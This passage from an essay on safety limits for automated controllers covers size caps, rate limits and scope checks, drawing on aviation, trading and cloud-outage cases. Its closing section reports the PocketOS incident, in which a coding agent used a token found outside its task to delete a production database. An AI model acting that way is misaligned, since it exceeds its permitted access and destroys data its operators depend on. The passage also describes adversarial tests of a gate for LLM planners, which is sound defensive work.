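At least $n_0 - B$ servers then remain, no matter how many orders the controller sends. Setting $n_0 - B = F$ gives B = 100 − 88 = 12.

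The floor and the budget allow the same number of removals only while load is steady. If load increases to 4,000, the floor rises to 98 and allows two removals from the original 100, but the budget still allows 12. The floor is therefore the better limit for the fleet. A budget suits actions whose effects nobody can model, such as an agent's emails or file deletions, because a manager can still decide how many are acceptable before a person reviews them.

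Whether a budget works depends on what refills it and when an action counts against it. A budget of 12 removals that refills every hour allows 24 in two hours, leaving 76 of 100 servers, so it limits the speed of removals but not their total. To limit the total, the budget should refill only when the system has recovered or a person has checked it. The gate should also count a removal as soon as it approves one. If it counts running servers instead, and a server takes a minute to finish its last requests before switching off, the gate could approve several orders while the count is still 100.

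### Repeated commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show what can happen when a limit applies to each command but not to their total. The plane has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. When the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the *angle of attack*) is high, these engines make the pilot's control column feel lighter than regulations allow. To correct this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushes the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

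The US aviation regulator's *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* (FAA, 2020) explains how the original version of MCAS worked. One command could move the stabilizer by at most 2.5 degrees, at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full command took about nine seconds. But each command moved the stabilizer by a set amount regardless of its current position. When the pilots raised the nose with their electric trim switches and then released them, MCAS reset. If the angle of attack measured by a single sensor was still high, MCAS issued another command five seconds later.

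On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 took off from Jakarta with an angle-of-attack sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) from KNKT, Indonesia's transport accident investigator, shows that MCAS, which automatically trims the nose down, activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. The crew, mostly the captain, kept trimming the nose back up, usually returning the trim to between 5 and 6 units (lower numbers mean more nose-down). The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were shorter. The trim was at 5.4 units when the next automatic command began.

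| Time since that command began | Automatic nose-down command | First officer's nose-up correction | Latest recorded setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 8 s | 1 s | 3.5 |
| 15 s | 3 s | 1 s, then 4 s | 3.4 |
| 27 s | 8 s | 2 s | 1.3 |
| 43 s | 4 s | 2 s | 0.3 |

None of these commands lasted longer than nine seconds, the length of a full command, but together they moved the stabilizer so far that the first officer could not hold the nose up, even with a recorded pull of 93 pounds and later 103 on the column. The crash killed all 189 people on board. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed with 157 people on board after another faulty angle reading triggered MCAS.

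According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated unwanted MCAS activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed the pilots would trim out each command. A limit on single steps is enough only if something returns the system to its starting point before the next step. On Flight 610 the captain did this 21 times but hadn't told the first officer that it was necessary, and the first officer didn't do it. Boeing's simulator tests had also covered only the 0.6 degrees that MCAS could command at high speed, not the full 2.5 degrees it could command at low speed.

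The limit on each command was one of several causes. KNKT also found faults in the sensor's repair, maintenance records, training and crew coordination. The crew of the aircraft's previous flight faced the same false reading and landed safely after switching off the electric trim, though they took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognize the problem.

The redesigned software limits the total in two ways. MCAS may now activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high, and the angle must fall well below the threshold before it can activate again. If the pilots interrupt a command, MCAS can later use only what remains of it. In the old design, the pilots' corrections reset the limit, which was a poor rule because a correction is a sign that something may be wrong.

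The other limit covers repeated activations. The software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set value, the software switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose the value so that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. This is the same reasoning as for the 88 servers, with the pilots as the fallback. The FAA doesn't expect this limit to be reached, since the new activation rule and a comparison of two sensors should prevent the situation, but it kept the limit as extra protection. With MCAS off, the aircraft would no longer meet the rules on how the controls feel.

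### Counting the total at Knight Capital

In trading, a series of small orders can do the same kind of damage even if no single order looks unusual. Knight Capital was a large US broker whose software handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million through an error that lasted 45 minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

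Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to the exchanges until the customer's order was filled. An old routine in the router, unused since 2003, relied on a counter to stop. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the routine. In 2012 a technician failed to copy new software to one of the router's eight servers. The new software used a setting that still switched on the old routine on that server. Without a working counter, the routine kept sending orders for customers whose orders had already been filled.

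Knight turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 397 million shares. That is about 100 shares per trade, so a cap on the size of each order would probably have stopped very little. Knight had a price cap that blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but it didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. It would not have stopped orders at ordinary prices anyway.

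A limit on the total would have caught the error, provided it added purchases and sales together instead of offsetting them. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others, which it had sold without owning. The sum at risk was $6.65 billion, because prices of the two groups can move separately. A budget that let sales offset purchases would have counted only $0.35 billion, about 5% of that exposure. The gate should therefore add up every action when limiting trades, payments or emails. Offsetting is reasonable for server capacity, since a new server replaces an old one.

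The account that collected these unwanted trades had a $2 million limit that applied to the sum of purchases and sales. At the average pace over the 45 minutes, Knight's positions would have passed $2 million in about one second. But no software connected that limit to the router, so the orders continued.

The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule that requires brokers to block orders once their total exceeds preset financial limits. The rule also requires brokers to block orders of erroneous size, checking both individual orders and orders placed over a short period. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

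EU law sets out a similar combination in more detail. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, governs firms that trade by algorithm. It separates checks before an order leaves the firm from live alerts and from checks after a trade. Article 15, in the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires these limits before an order leaves:

| Required limit | What it blocks |
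|---|---|
| Price collar | Orders outside set prices, both singly and over a period |
| Maximum value and maximum volume | Single orders of uncommon size |
| Message limit | Too many new, changed or cancelled orders |
| Execution throttle | Any further trading by a strategy after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated person re-enables it |
| Firm's own risk thresholds | Orders that risk taking the firm past them |

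The regulation requires firms to count every order toward these limits as soon as they send it, whereas Knight's position limits had left out orders still waiting for a trade. Article 15 doesn't set the numbers, so a firm can comply with limits too loose to help. A companion rule, the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, provides some backup by requiring trading venues to apply their own price, value and volume limits, but these apply only to single orders. The execution throttle and the thresholds on the firm's total risk are the parts of RTS 6 that are useful against an error like Knight's.

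### Clipping or refusing

When an action is too large, the gate can refuse it or *clip* it, which means reducing it to the limit. Clipping makes sense when the action is probably in the right direction and only its size is wrong. If load is climbing and the controller tries to add 40 servers when the limit allows only 20 more, adding 20 is much better than adding none.

If the controller orders the removal of 30 servers when the limit is 12, it has probably misread the load or ignored how long new servers take to start. Clipping the order to 12 would still make the largest permitted removal when there is reason to doubt the controller. A small error in the load reading or the recovery time could then break the invariant. Refusing the order costs a little money until the next decision. A sensible rule is therefore to clip additions and refuse removals that exceed the limit.

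Clipping can also hide a fault, because the system's records may show only orders of normal size even if the controller keeps proposing absurdly large ones. The gate should record the original proposal and alert someone when it clips repeatedly. If the gate refuses oversized orders instead, a simple controller may keep sending the same order and achieve nothing. Including the current limit in the refusal helps the controller propose a smaller order.

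A designer can also combine the two, clipping orders slightly above the limit and refusing those far above it. For example, the gate could reduce an order for 14 removals to 12 but refuse an order for 30. The designer has to use judgment to choose the cutoff between clipping and refusing, because the calculation that gives the limit doesn't determine it.

The choice between shrinking an action and blocking it is easier in trading. RTS 6 requires firms to block or cancel orders that break a price collar, and it doesn't include shrinking them as an option. A smaller order might still have the wrong price, and it would no longer be the order the customer placed.

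### Hard limits and warnings

An operator cannot override a *hard limit*, while a *soft limit* produces a warning that an authorized person can override. Soft limits can be useful because many thresholds are partly guesses. If a limit is based on last year's largest order, an order above it may be a mistake or may come from a new customer, and a person can often tell which.

The case against them is that they depend on someone noticing the warning and acting in time. Before the market opened on the morning of Knight's loss, its systems sent staff 97 emails that named the faulty routine, but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. When trading began, senior employees did see a large position building up on a monitoring screen. The screen produced no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits, so anyone looking at it had to know the $2 million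 figure already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. According to the SEC, the limit was in Knight's records but had no effect on its orders.

Better-designed warnings would have helped, but probably not enough. Knight was adding an average of about $150 million of positions every minute, so even an employee who understood the problem within five minutes would have been too late to prevent a very large loss. A soft limit is suitable when the action can wait for someone to answer the warning. If the action goes ahead before anyone answers, the limit informs people but doesn't stop the action.

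Under RTS 6, a firm may release a blocked order only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the release, and a designated person must authorize it. These conditions prevent a common problem in which someone raises a limit for one urgent case and nobody lowers it again.

The two types work well together when the soft limit is stricter than the hard one. For the fleet, an order that leaves 92 or more servers could go through immediately. An order that leaves 88 to 91 could wait for an operator, who may know that an advertising campaign is about to start. An order that leaves fewer than 88 should fail even if the operator approves it, because knowing about the campaign doesn't change how long a server takes to start. A controller, such as an AI agent, should never be able to confirm its own oversized actions, because the soft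 limit would then have no effect.

### Size limits for an AI operator

*ARBITER* (Habibi and Leon-Garcia, 2026) applies several of these limits to a system that repairs slow online services. The services run on Kubernetes, software that manages identical copies of programs, called replicas, across a group of machines. A planner, which can be a set of fixed rules or a language model, reads a summary of the problem and proposes one repair. Separate code that does not use a language model then checks the proposal.

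The planner has four actions. It can add one replica, add up to a tenth of a processor core, evict one replica from its machine so that it restarts elsewhere, or return a service to its previous software version. Each plan has caps on the change in replicas, processor use and memory, and on the number of evictions. Before a plan runs, further checks compare the resulting totals with the resource quota for that group of services and make sure that an eviction won't leave too few replicas running. A planner that keeps adding one replica at a time should therefore run into the quota, even though every step is within its cap.

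Habibi and Leon-Garcia gave the checker 11 adversarial inputs, including requests for 99 replicas and for 50 processor cores, a command to delete a whole group of services, and incomplete or malformed proposals. The checker refused all 11. The researchers also replayed 78 recorded answers from three of Anthropic's models, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The checker allowed 77 of them. The other asked for three replicas when the cap was one, and the checker refused it instead of reducing the request to one replica.

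These results show that the code enforces its caps on the cases tried, but they are weaker evidence about safety in use. Even if the 11 inputs had been a random sample of dangerous proposals, a perfect score would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with the checker missing almost a quarter of such proposals. The inputs weren't random, and the examples Habibi and Leon-Garcia describe are single proposals with an obvious defect. A long run of permitted plans, the pattern behind the Lion Air and Knight cases, would be a harder test. The replay also doesn't measure false refusals, because nobody established whether three replicas would have done harm.

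Every plan in the experiments also needed approval before it could run. The test program automatically approved any plan that passed the checks, so the experiments tested neither a human reviewer's judgment nor the system's planned autonomous modes. The live tests ran on four machines, with three to five repetitions of each condition. In one live test, a fault showed up in one service but came from another. Sonnet, which proposed the repairs, chose the right service in all five runs.

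### What a limit costs

A limit can make a good controller behave badly, through a problem control engineers call *integrator windup*. Many controllers keep a running total of past errors to correct small, persistent ones. If a limit blocks the correction, the error persists and the total keeps growing. When conditions reverse, the controller doesn't respond until errors in the opposite direction have brought the total back down.

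The fleet can show the effect. Suppose the controller has a target *T* and stores a desired fleet size *u*, which it adjusts at every decision by a quarter of the gap between the target and the actual number of servers *n*:

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \tfrac{1}{4}\,(T_k - n_k).$$

The controller's target is 80 servers, but the gate clips its orders and holds the fleet at 88. Starting from *u* = 88, the stored value falls by ¼ × 8 = 2 at every decision and reaches 8 after ten minutes, or 40 decisions. Load then rises and the target becomes 108. The stored value climbs by ¼ × 20 = 5 per decision, so it needs 16 decisions to get back to 88. For those four minutes the controller requests no new servers, although the fleet is 20 short of its target. The baseline would have to order them instead.

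The usual fix is to tell the controller what the gate did. If the controller resets *u* to 88 each time the gate clips its order, it orders 93 servers at the first decision after the target changes. Another method is to stop adding up errors while the limit is active. Both methods need a controller that accepts this information, and a designer can't assume that an untrusted controller will. The redesigned MCAS makes a related correction. If a pilot moves the column and interrupts the stabilizer's return to its earlier position, the new software accounts for the interruption and completes the return afterward. A language-model agent can have a similar problem even without a running total. If its next plan assumes that it removed 30 servers when the gate allowed 12, the plan starts from the wrong number of servers.

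Rejecting actions doesn't prevent windup. After each rejection, a controller of this kind requests an even larger change, which the gate also rejects, so the fleet never changes.

The other drawback is that a cap can block a large correction when the system needs one. Suppose load is 4,000 requests per second, all 100 servers are running, and a zone of 20 fails just after a decision. The remaining 80 can handle exactly 4,000. Load may reach 4,900 within 180 seconds, which would take 98 servers, so the next order must be for 18. If the gate applies its 10% cap to additions as well, it cuts the order to 8. After 180 seconds the fleet can handle only 4,400 requests per second, so if load has reached 4,900, about a tenth of requests go unanswered. The fleet would have been overloaded before then even without the cap, but the cap makes the overload longer and worse.

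For this reason, the cap on additions should be much looser than the cap on removals, and the baseline's orders should have their own limit, here the ceiling of 120 servers. Designers should be especially careful with caps based on past operation. Emergencies are rare, so a month of records may contain no order as large as the one a failed zone requires, and a cap just above the largest recorded order would block it.

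## Limiting how fast and how often a controller may act

Rate limits restrict how soon a controller may act again, which a size limit doesn't do. Their main purpose is to give people or monitoring software time to stop a controller that goes wrong before it has done much damage. But they also slow down a controller that is acting correctly, which can be dangerous in an emergency or when the controller reacts to the results of its own actions.

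### Four ways to limit a rate

A *slew limit* bounds how much a setting may change per unit of time. If the setting is now $u_k$, the controller proposes $u_{\text{prop}}$ and a time Δt has passed since the last change, a gate with slew limit *R* applies

$$u_{k+1} = u_k + \max\bigl(-R\,\Delta t,\ \min(R\,\Delta t,\ u_{\text{prop}} - u_k)\bigr).$$

Suppose a valve is 40% open, the limit is 2 percentage points per second and the gate acts every half second. If the controller requests 70%, the valve moves one point at a time and takes 15 seconds to get there. The designer should also set a maximum for Δt. Otherwise, after a minute without changes, the formula would let the valve jump across its whole range.

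A slew limit suits continuous settings, such as valve positions, because every value on the way to the target is usable. It makes no sense for a command like "restart this machine", which has no halfway point.

For discrete commands, the simplest limit is a *cooldown*, a minimum wait *c* between actions:

```
if now - last_approved >= c:
    approve the action
    last_approved = now
else:
    refuse it
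```

A cooldown is most useful when an action takes time to show its effect. A controller that checks response times every 15 seconds and orders a server whenever they are slow could place ten more orders before the first server starts. A cooldown as long as the startup time makes the controller wait for the result of one order before placing another. Only approved actions should restart the cooldown, because otherwise a controller that keeps sending requests during the cooldown would extend it indefinitely.

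A *token bucket* allows short bursts but limits the long-run rate. The bucket holds at most *B* tokens and gains *r* tokens per minute, and each action costs tokens in proportion to its size:

```
tokens = min(B, tokens + r * minutes_since_last_check)
if tokens >= cost:
    tokens = tokens - cost
    approve the action
else:
    refuse it
```

With *B* = 4 and *r* = 4, a controller that has been idle for a minute can remove four servers at once, then one every 15 seconds. This suits commands that come in clusters, such as restarting the few machines that one fault has affected.

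A *rolling-window budget* allows a total of *N* within any period of length *W*:

```
used = total cost of actions approved in the last W minutes
if used + cost <= N:
    approve the action and store its time and cost
else:
    refuse it
```

A sliding-window limit stops counting an action once the action is older than the window length *W*, unlike a cumulative budget. It is stricter than a counter that resets on the hour. With a limit of 12 an hour, such a counter would allow 12 removals at 9:59 and another 12 at 10:00.

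Rolling budgets suit commands that should be rare. Smith and Pai (2026), in *Governance Framework for AI-Mediated Autonomous Network Device Management*, propose several for language-model agents that repair routers and switches. By default, an agent may make five repairs an hour in total and three a day to any one target, or one a day if the repair can't be undone. If the hourly budget runs out while problems remain, the agent must call a person. The gate that enforces these budgets counts actions from stored records, so restarting the agent doesn't reset them. If the gate can't read the records, it treats the budget as used up. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and it gives no reason for the specific limits.

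| Mechanism | Most it allows in a time *T* | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Slew limit *R* | *RT* | Continuous settings |
| Cooldown *c*, with at most *s* units per action | About *s*(*T*/*c* + 1) | Discrete commands with delayed effects |
| Token bucket with capacity *B* and refill rate *r* | *B* + *rT* | Discrete commands that come in bursts |
| Rolling budget of *N* per window *W* | *N*, if *T* is shorter than *W* | Discrete commands that should be rare |

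### Setting the rate

The middle column of this table is what matters for safety. Let *T* be the time from a controller's first bad action until someone or something stops it. Let *M* be the margin, meaning how much change the system can take before the fallback can no longer keep the invariant. The gate must not allow more than *M* in time *T*, so for a steady rate

$$\text{rate} \times T \le M.$$

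The server fleet has a margin of 12 servers at a load of 3,500. If staff need 2 minutes to stop a bad controller and load is steady, the gate can allow up to 12 / 2 = 6 removals a minute. Allowing bursts lowers this limit. A full token bucket that holds 4 lets the controller remove 4 servers at once, in addition to those allowed by the refill rate *r*, so 4 + 2*r* ≤ 12 and *r* can be at most 4 a minute.

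*T* is the hardest number to estimate. It includes the time it takes for symptoms to appear, for an alarm to reach someone, to identify the responsible controller, and to switch it off. A designer should use a bad case, such as a fault at night, instead of an average. In the Cloudflare outage, 50 minutes passed before an engineer stopped the cleanup task. Limiting deletions to one a minute, instead of about 22, would have kept the damage to 50 address blocks.

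Growing load shrinks the permitted rate, because it uses up the same margin as removals. If load rises by *g* requests per second each second, it consumes 60*g*/50 servers' worth of margin every minute. The rule becomes

$$\text{removals per minute} \le \frac{M}{T} - \frac{60g}{50}.$$

| Load growth *g* | Margin that load uses up in 2 minutes | Removals allowed per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 servers | 6 |
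| 1 | 2.4 servers | 4.8 |
| 2.5 | 6 servers | 3 |
| 5 (the maximum) | 12 servers | 0 |

In the worst case, no removal rate is safe for this fleet if stopping the controller takes 2 minutes. The designer can keep a larger margin or stop the controller faster. An automatic halt within one minute would allow 12 − 6 = 6 removals a minute even at maximum growth. The margin also depends on the load when the fault begins. At a steady load of 4,000, the fleet can spare only two servers, so with a 2-minute stopping time the limit is one removal a minute.

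The rate limit adds little if the gate already enforces a correct floor on the number of servers, but it becomes important when the floor is wrong. In the earlier example, where the load reading is stuck at 1,000, the gate would compute a floor of 38 servers. A limit of 6 removals a minute doesn't use the load reading, so under steady load it would still leave 88 servers running after 2 minutes.

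However, a rate limit can't help when a single action does all the damage. The PocketOS agent deleted a database with one call. An action like that needs a delay before it takes effect, a scope limit or a person's approval.

Some systems need another bound because carrying out actions takes up capacity. Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, studied learned controllers that defend a network against attacks. To block suspicious traffic, these controllers rely on a central program that installs new rules in the network's switches. If *d* is the number of requests waiting for that program, then

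$$d_{t+1} = \max(0,\ d_t + \text{new requests} - \text{requests served}).$$

If requests arrive faster than the program can serve them, the queue grows and even correct decisions to block take effect late. The gate therefore tightens its limits as the queue gets longer. In an emulated network, the share of runs with a catastrophic overload fell from 11.6% to 2.3% as the system revised its safety rules. Those rules covered more than action rates, and language models proposed the revisions, so the result doesn't show how much the rate limits contributed.

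### What Amazon changed after the S3 outage

After the 2017 S3 outage, AWS slowed the tool it uses to remove server capacity and blocked it from taking any subsystem below a minimum capacity. The slower rate gives people time to catch a wrong input, and the minimum protects each subsystem even if nobody is watching. AWS didn't publish the rate or the minimums.

AWS routinely removed servers from S3, which it had designed to lose significant capacity with little effect on customers. But AWS had not fully restarted the two affected subsystems in its larger regions for many years, and S3 had grown massively in that time. The restart and its safety checks took longer than expected. A limit based on an old recovery time can therefore become unsafe as the system grows. AWS also brought forward work to divide one of the subsystems into smaller parts that it could restart faster and test separately.

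For the first two hours, AWS couldn't update the status of individual services on its public dashboard, because the dashboard's administration console depended on S3. An alarm or stop switch with such a dependency would make *T* much longer during an outage.

### How a slew limit adds delay

A slew limit can destabilize a system that was stable without it. To see why, suppose a controller sends a control surface on an aircraft's tail a sine-wave command that swings *A* degrees either way with a period of *P* seconds. The command's greatest speed is 2π*A*/*P* degrees per second. If the slew limit *R* is higher than that, the surface follows the command exactly.

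If *R* is much lower, the surface falls behind. When the command reaches its peak and turns back, the surface is still below it and keeps moving up. It reverses only when it meets the command on its way down. The surface therefore moves at constant speed in one direction and then the other, which gives a triangular wave with a height of *RP*/4. It turns back later than the command by

$$\text{delay} = \frac{P}{2\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{RP}{4A}\right).$$

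For a period of 2 seconds and a limit of 20 degrees per second, this gives:

| Swing of the command | Swing of the surface | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| ±6° | ±6° | None |
| ±12° | ±10° | 0.19 s |
| ±20° | ±10° | 0.33 s |
| ±40° | ±10° | 0.42 s |

(The formula holds once the limit is active throughout the cycle, which here takes a swing of about 12 degrees.)

The delay grows with the size of the command, so a system can behave well during small corrections and badly during large ones. Suppose a pilot sees too little response and pushes harder. The larger command increases the delay, the correction arrives late, and the aircraft overshoots. The pilot then reverses with an even larger command. Engineers call the resulting swings a *pilot-induced oscillation*, although the aircraft's design is usually the cause.

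The National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) describes how suddenly this can happen. Testers flew an F-14 fighter with a backup control module that cut the maximum speed of its tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. They knew the risk, so they approached a tanker aircraft in small steps, and the fighter handled well until it was about 5 feet from the refueling basket. On contact it began to oscillate so violently that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees. In a later flight with a similar oscillation, instruments showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds, when the task changed from keeping formation to hitting the basket. The small steps had never produced a command large enough to reveal the problem. Tests of a slew limit should therefore include large, fast reversals.

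### The YF-22 and Gripen accidents

On April 25, 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, made a low pass over a runway at Edwards Air Force Base. When the pilot raised the landing gear to climb away, at a height of about 40 feet, the nose began to swing up and down. After four or five swings the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot escaped, but the aircraft was destroyed.

According to the National Research Council, raising the landing gear triggered the oscillation by making the same stick movement command a much larger change in pitch. The aircraft's swiveling engine nozzles were on, although test procedures required them to be off at low altitude, and nobody had designed or analyzed the control software for that combination. Small stick movements then brought the tail surfaces close to their rate limit of 60 degrees per second. At the oscillation's frequency of 0.67 cycles per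 second, a tail moving constantly at that limit would swing about 22 degrees either way, and the recording shows about 20. So the tail was at its limit for most of each cycle, which added delay to a control loop that was already too sensitive.

Rate limits contributed more directly to two accidents involving the JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter. Engineers from its maker, Saab, described the accidents in *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), published by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group. In the first, turbulence disturbed an aircraft that was very sensitive in roll. Once the control surfaces reached their rate limits, an oscillation developed in roll and then in pitch.

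The second happened in front of a crowd at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot leveled the wings abruptly, which drove the control surfaces to their position limit and soon to their rate limit. The aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected, and the pilot moved the stick fully the other way. The delay between stick movement and pitch response grew from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt.

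The Gripen is unstable without constant automatic corrections, which use the same control surfaces as the pilot's commands. When the pilot's commands required the surfaces to move as fast as they could, no speed was left for the corrections. A gate can create the same conflict if one rate limit covers both routine optimization and the actions that keep a system stable, but separate limits avoid it.

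Saab knew before the second accident that extreme stick movements could cause a loss of control. Its engineers had defined a solution for production aircraft months earlier, but the company kept flying because only a few aircraft were involved, under controlled conditions. The solution makes a control surface reverse direction as soon as the command reverses, even if the surface hasn't reached the position the pilot asked for. This removes much of the delay, but the surface's position then no longer matches the command, and the software has to correct the difference carefully. The aircraft also responds less sharply to sudden inputs.

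These cases don't prove that rate limits start such oscillations. The National Research Council found rate-limited surfaces in most of the severe oscillations for which recordings exist, but a large oscillation requires fast movement and would reach the limit whatever started it. Mitchell, Kish and Seo note in *A flight investigation of pilot-induced oscillation due to rate limiting* that many of the aircraft seem to have been prone to oscillate before they reached their limits, and that experimental data on causation were lacking. Better evidence that the delay matters comes from a 1992 flight experiment by the German aerospace center DLR, which AGARD also reports. The test aircraft developed an oscillation with an ordinary rate limit but not when the control surface reversed immediately. This was a demonstration on one aircraft, but it fits the arithmetic and suggests that a rate limit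 can make a manageable weakness dangerous.

Most of the rate limits in these accidents came from how fast the hydraulic machinery could move. Systems Technology, Inc.'s *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot Induced Oscillations* notes that designers also add rate limits in software to protect an aircraft's structure. The same delay formula applies to both kinds of limit and to a slew limit in a gate.

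A rate limit can start an oscillation only if the controller's actions affect what it measures. If the server controller measures only incoming load, a rate limit delays its response but can't start an oscillation, because adding servers doesn't change the load. If it measures response times, it may keep ordering servers while the first ones are starting, end up with too many, and then remove too many. Telling the controller which actions the gate has approved but the system has not yet completed reduces this problem.

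### Faster limits toward safety

A rate limit can also be too low to counter a disturbance. After an F/A-22 fighter crossed another aircraft's wake, its tail surfaces moved at their maximum rate throughout a growing oscillation but could not stop it, according to FlightGlobal's *Wake turbulence led to overstressing and $3.6 million-worth of damage to airframe*.

The server fleet has the same problem if the gate applies its limit of 6 servers a minute to additions. In the earlier example, where a zone fails at a load of 4,000 requests per second, the remaining 80 servers can handle only 4,000, but load can reach 4,900 before the first new servers start. Adding 6 servers a minute only matches the growth in load, so the fleet stays about 900 requests per second short until load reaches its ceiling of 6,000, and catches up after about 580 seconds. Without the limit, the baseline would order at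 least 18 servers immediately, keep ordering as load grew, and end the overload in about 180 seconds.

Rate limits, like size caps, should therefore be looser for changes that restore margin than for changes that use it up. Stopping a controller should likewise never require waiting for a token or a cooldown. Smith and Pai similarly require that a person be able to revoke an agent's authority at once.

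Allowing faster action toward safety only works if the gate can tell which direction is safe. An aircraft's tail has no such direction, since a fast movement either way can save the aircraft or break it. In AWS's October 2025 outage, an automatic rule meant to improve safety by removing failed servers instead removed healthy capacity, because the health checks were wrong. Even when a controller may act quickly toward safety, the total change should therefore be capped.

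Sometimes the best response to an emergency is to do nothing. Smith and Pai forbid all repairs while a network is recalculating its routes, because networks often repair themselves in this state and automated changes could interfere. Their system infers the state from two or more simultaneous critical faults of certain kinds. They argue that a missed repair generally does less harm than a wrong one. That is plausible for a network that can heal itself, but not for the server fleet, where waiting lets load outgrow capacity. A designer has to consider what happens if the controller does nothing for as long as the limit lasts.

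### When the controller knows the limit

The arithmetic so far is based on the assumption that a controller behaves the same way near a limit as it does far from it. Stock markets offer a test of that assumption. Many exchanges have *circuit breakers*, rules that temporarily halt trading when prices fall by a set amount. They work like a cooldown for the whole market, and traders know the thresholds in advance.

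Critics argue that a circuit breaker can pull prices toward the threshold that triggers it, which economists call the *magnet effect*. A trader who might otherwise hold a share through a 4% fall may sell if a halt at 5% would prevent selling later. These sales push prices down, which makes the halt more likely and gives other traders a reason to sell.

China's experience in January 2016 seemed to fit this argument. A new rule, which took effect on January 4, the first trading day of the year, halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Prices fell from the opening that day, and the first halt came at about 1:13 p.m., according to CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016). When trading resumed, prices plunged again, and the market closed for the day. On January 7 the market was open for only 29 minutes, according to CISI's *Circuit breakers*.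 The regulator then suspended the rule. A spokesman said the rule had not been the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016).

Two bad days can't settle the question, because prices might have fallen just as fast without a circuit breaker. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) offers stronger support for the magnet effect. In its mathematical model, price swings grow sharply as prices approach the threshold, which makes a halt more likely, and trading activity jumps. The paper's analysis of market data agreed with these predictions. In the model, the overall effect of circuit breakers on investors can still be positive or negative.

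Contrary to the common criticism of the rule, an analysis of intraday price movements in China found no magnet effect. Fortune noted that circuit breakers in the United States, South Korea and Japan had worked better. The design of the Chinese rule may explain some of the difference. Its second threshold was only two percentage points beyond the first, so traders returning from the 15-minute halt had good reason to fear being unable to trade for the rest of the day.

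This applies to an automatic controller only to the extent that it can anticipate the limit. A learned controller trained with the gate in place might rush, for example by removing servers early in case it has no budget left later, whereas a fixed rule that ignores the gate won't. The incentive to rush is stronger when several controllers share one budget, because another controller may take whatever one leaves unused, much as traders compete to sell before a halt. Giving each controller its own budget removes that competition.

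Hiding the limits from the controller would prevent this kind of planning, but it could also lead the controller to propose more actions that the gate would refuse. To avoid this, Smith and Pai recommend telling a language model how much of its budget remains. Sharing the limits is probably better for most agents, provided someone checks whether they act more often just before a budget runs out or a window closes. If they do, a limit that tightens gradually gives them less reason to rush than one that stops all actions at a known point.

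## Limiting what an action may touch

A small, slow action can still do great harm if it affects the wrong thing, as the PocketOS deletion did. To enforce a scope limit, the gate must determine what an action will affect, which is often more than the target named in the command.

### The named target and everything behind it

In February 2026, a Cloudflare cleanup task selected every customer's address blocks because its filter was empty. Tuber and Trumic report that for about 300 of the 1,100 blocks that went offline, Cloudflare's servers also lost the settings that connect those blocks to its services. Engineers finished restoring the settings more than four hours after they had stopped the task.

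| Why an action reaches further than its target | Example | What the gate should check |
|---|---|---|
| A filter selects more than intended | Cloudflare's cleanup task | The full list of selected objects |
| The target contains other things | The PocketOS volume, which held backups | Everything stored inside the target |
| Other systems depend on the target | The servers removed in the S3 outage | A map of dependencies |
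| The system copies the change elsewhere | Cloudflare's outage of November 2025 | Every place that receives a copy |

The first row is the easiest to handle. The gate runs the query, counts the objects and compares them with the permitted targets. A cap of 20 blocks per run would have stopped the cleanup task before its first deletion. If the action is allowed, the gate should pass on the list of objects instead of the original filter, because the filter might match different objects by the time it runs.

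### What the PocketOS token allowed

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, PocketOS founder Jer Crane reports that the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing. When its credentials didn't match, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete any volume in the account. The agent used it to delete the production database.

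The deletion also removed the backups, because Railway kept them in the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could then find was three months old. Abdelwahab gives a different account for Railway, in which the deletion made the backups look unavailable, but the company also kept disaster backups at another site. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane later confirmed the data had been restored.

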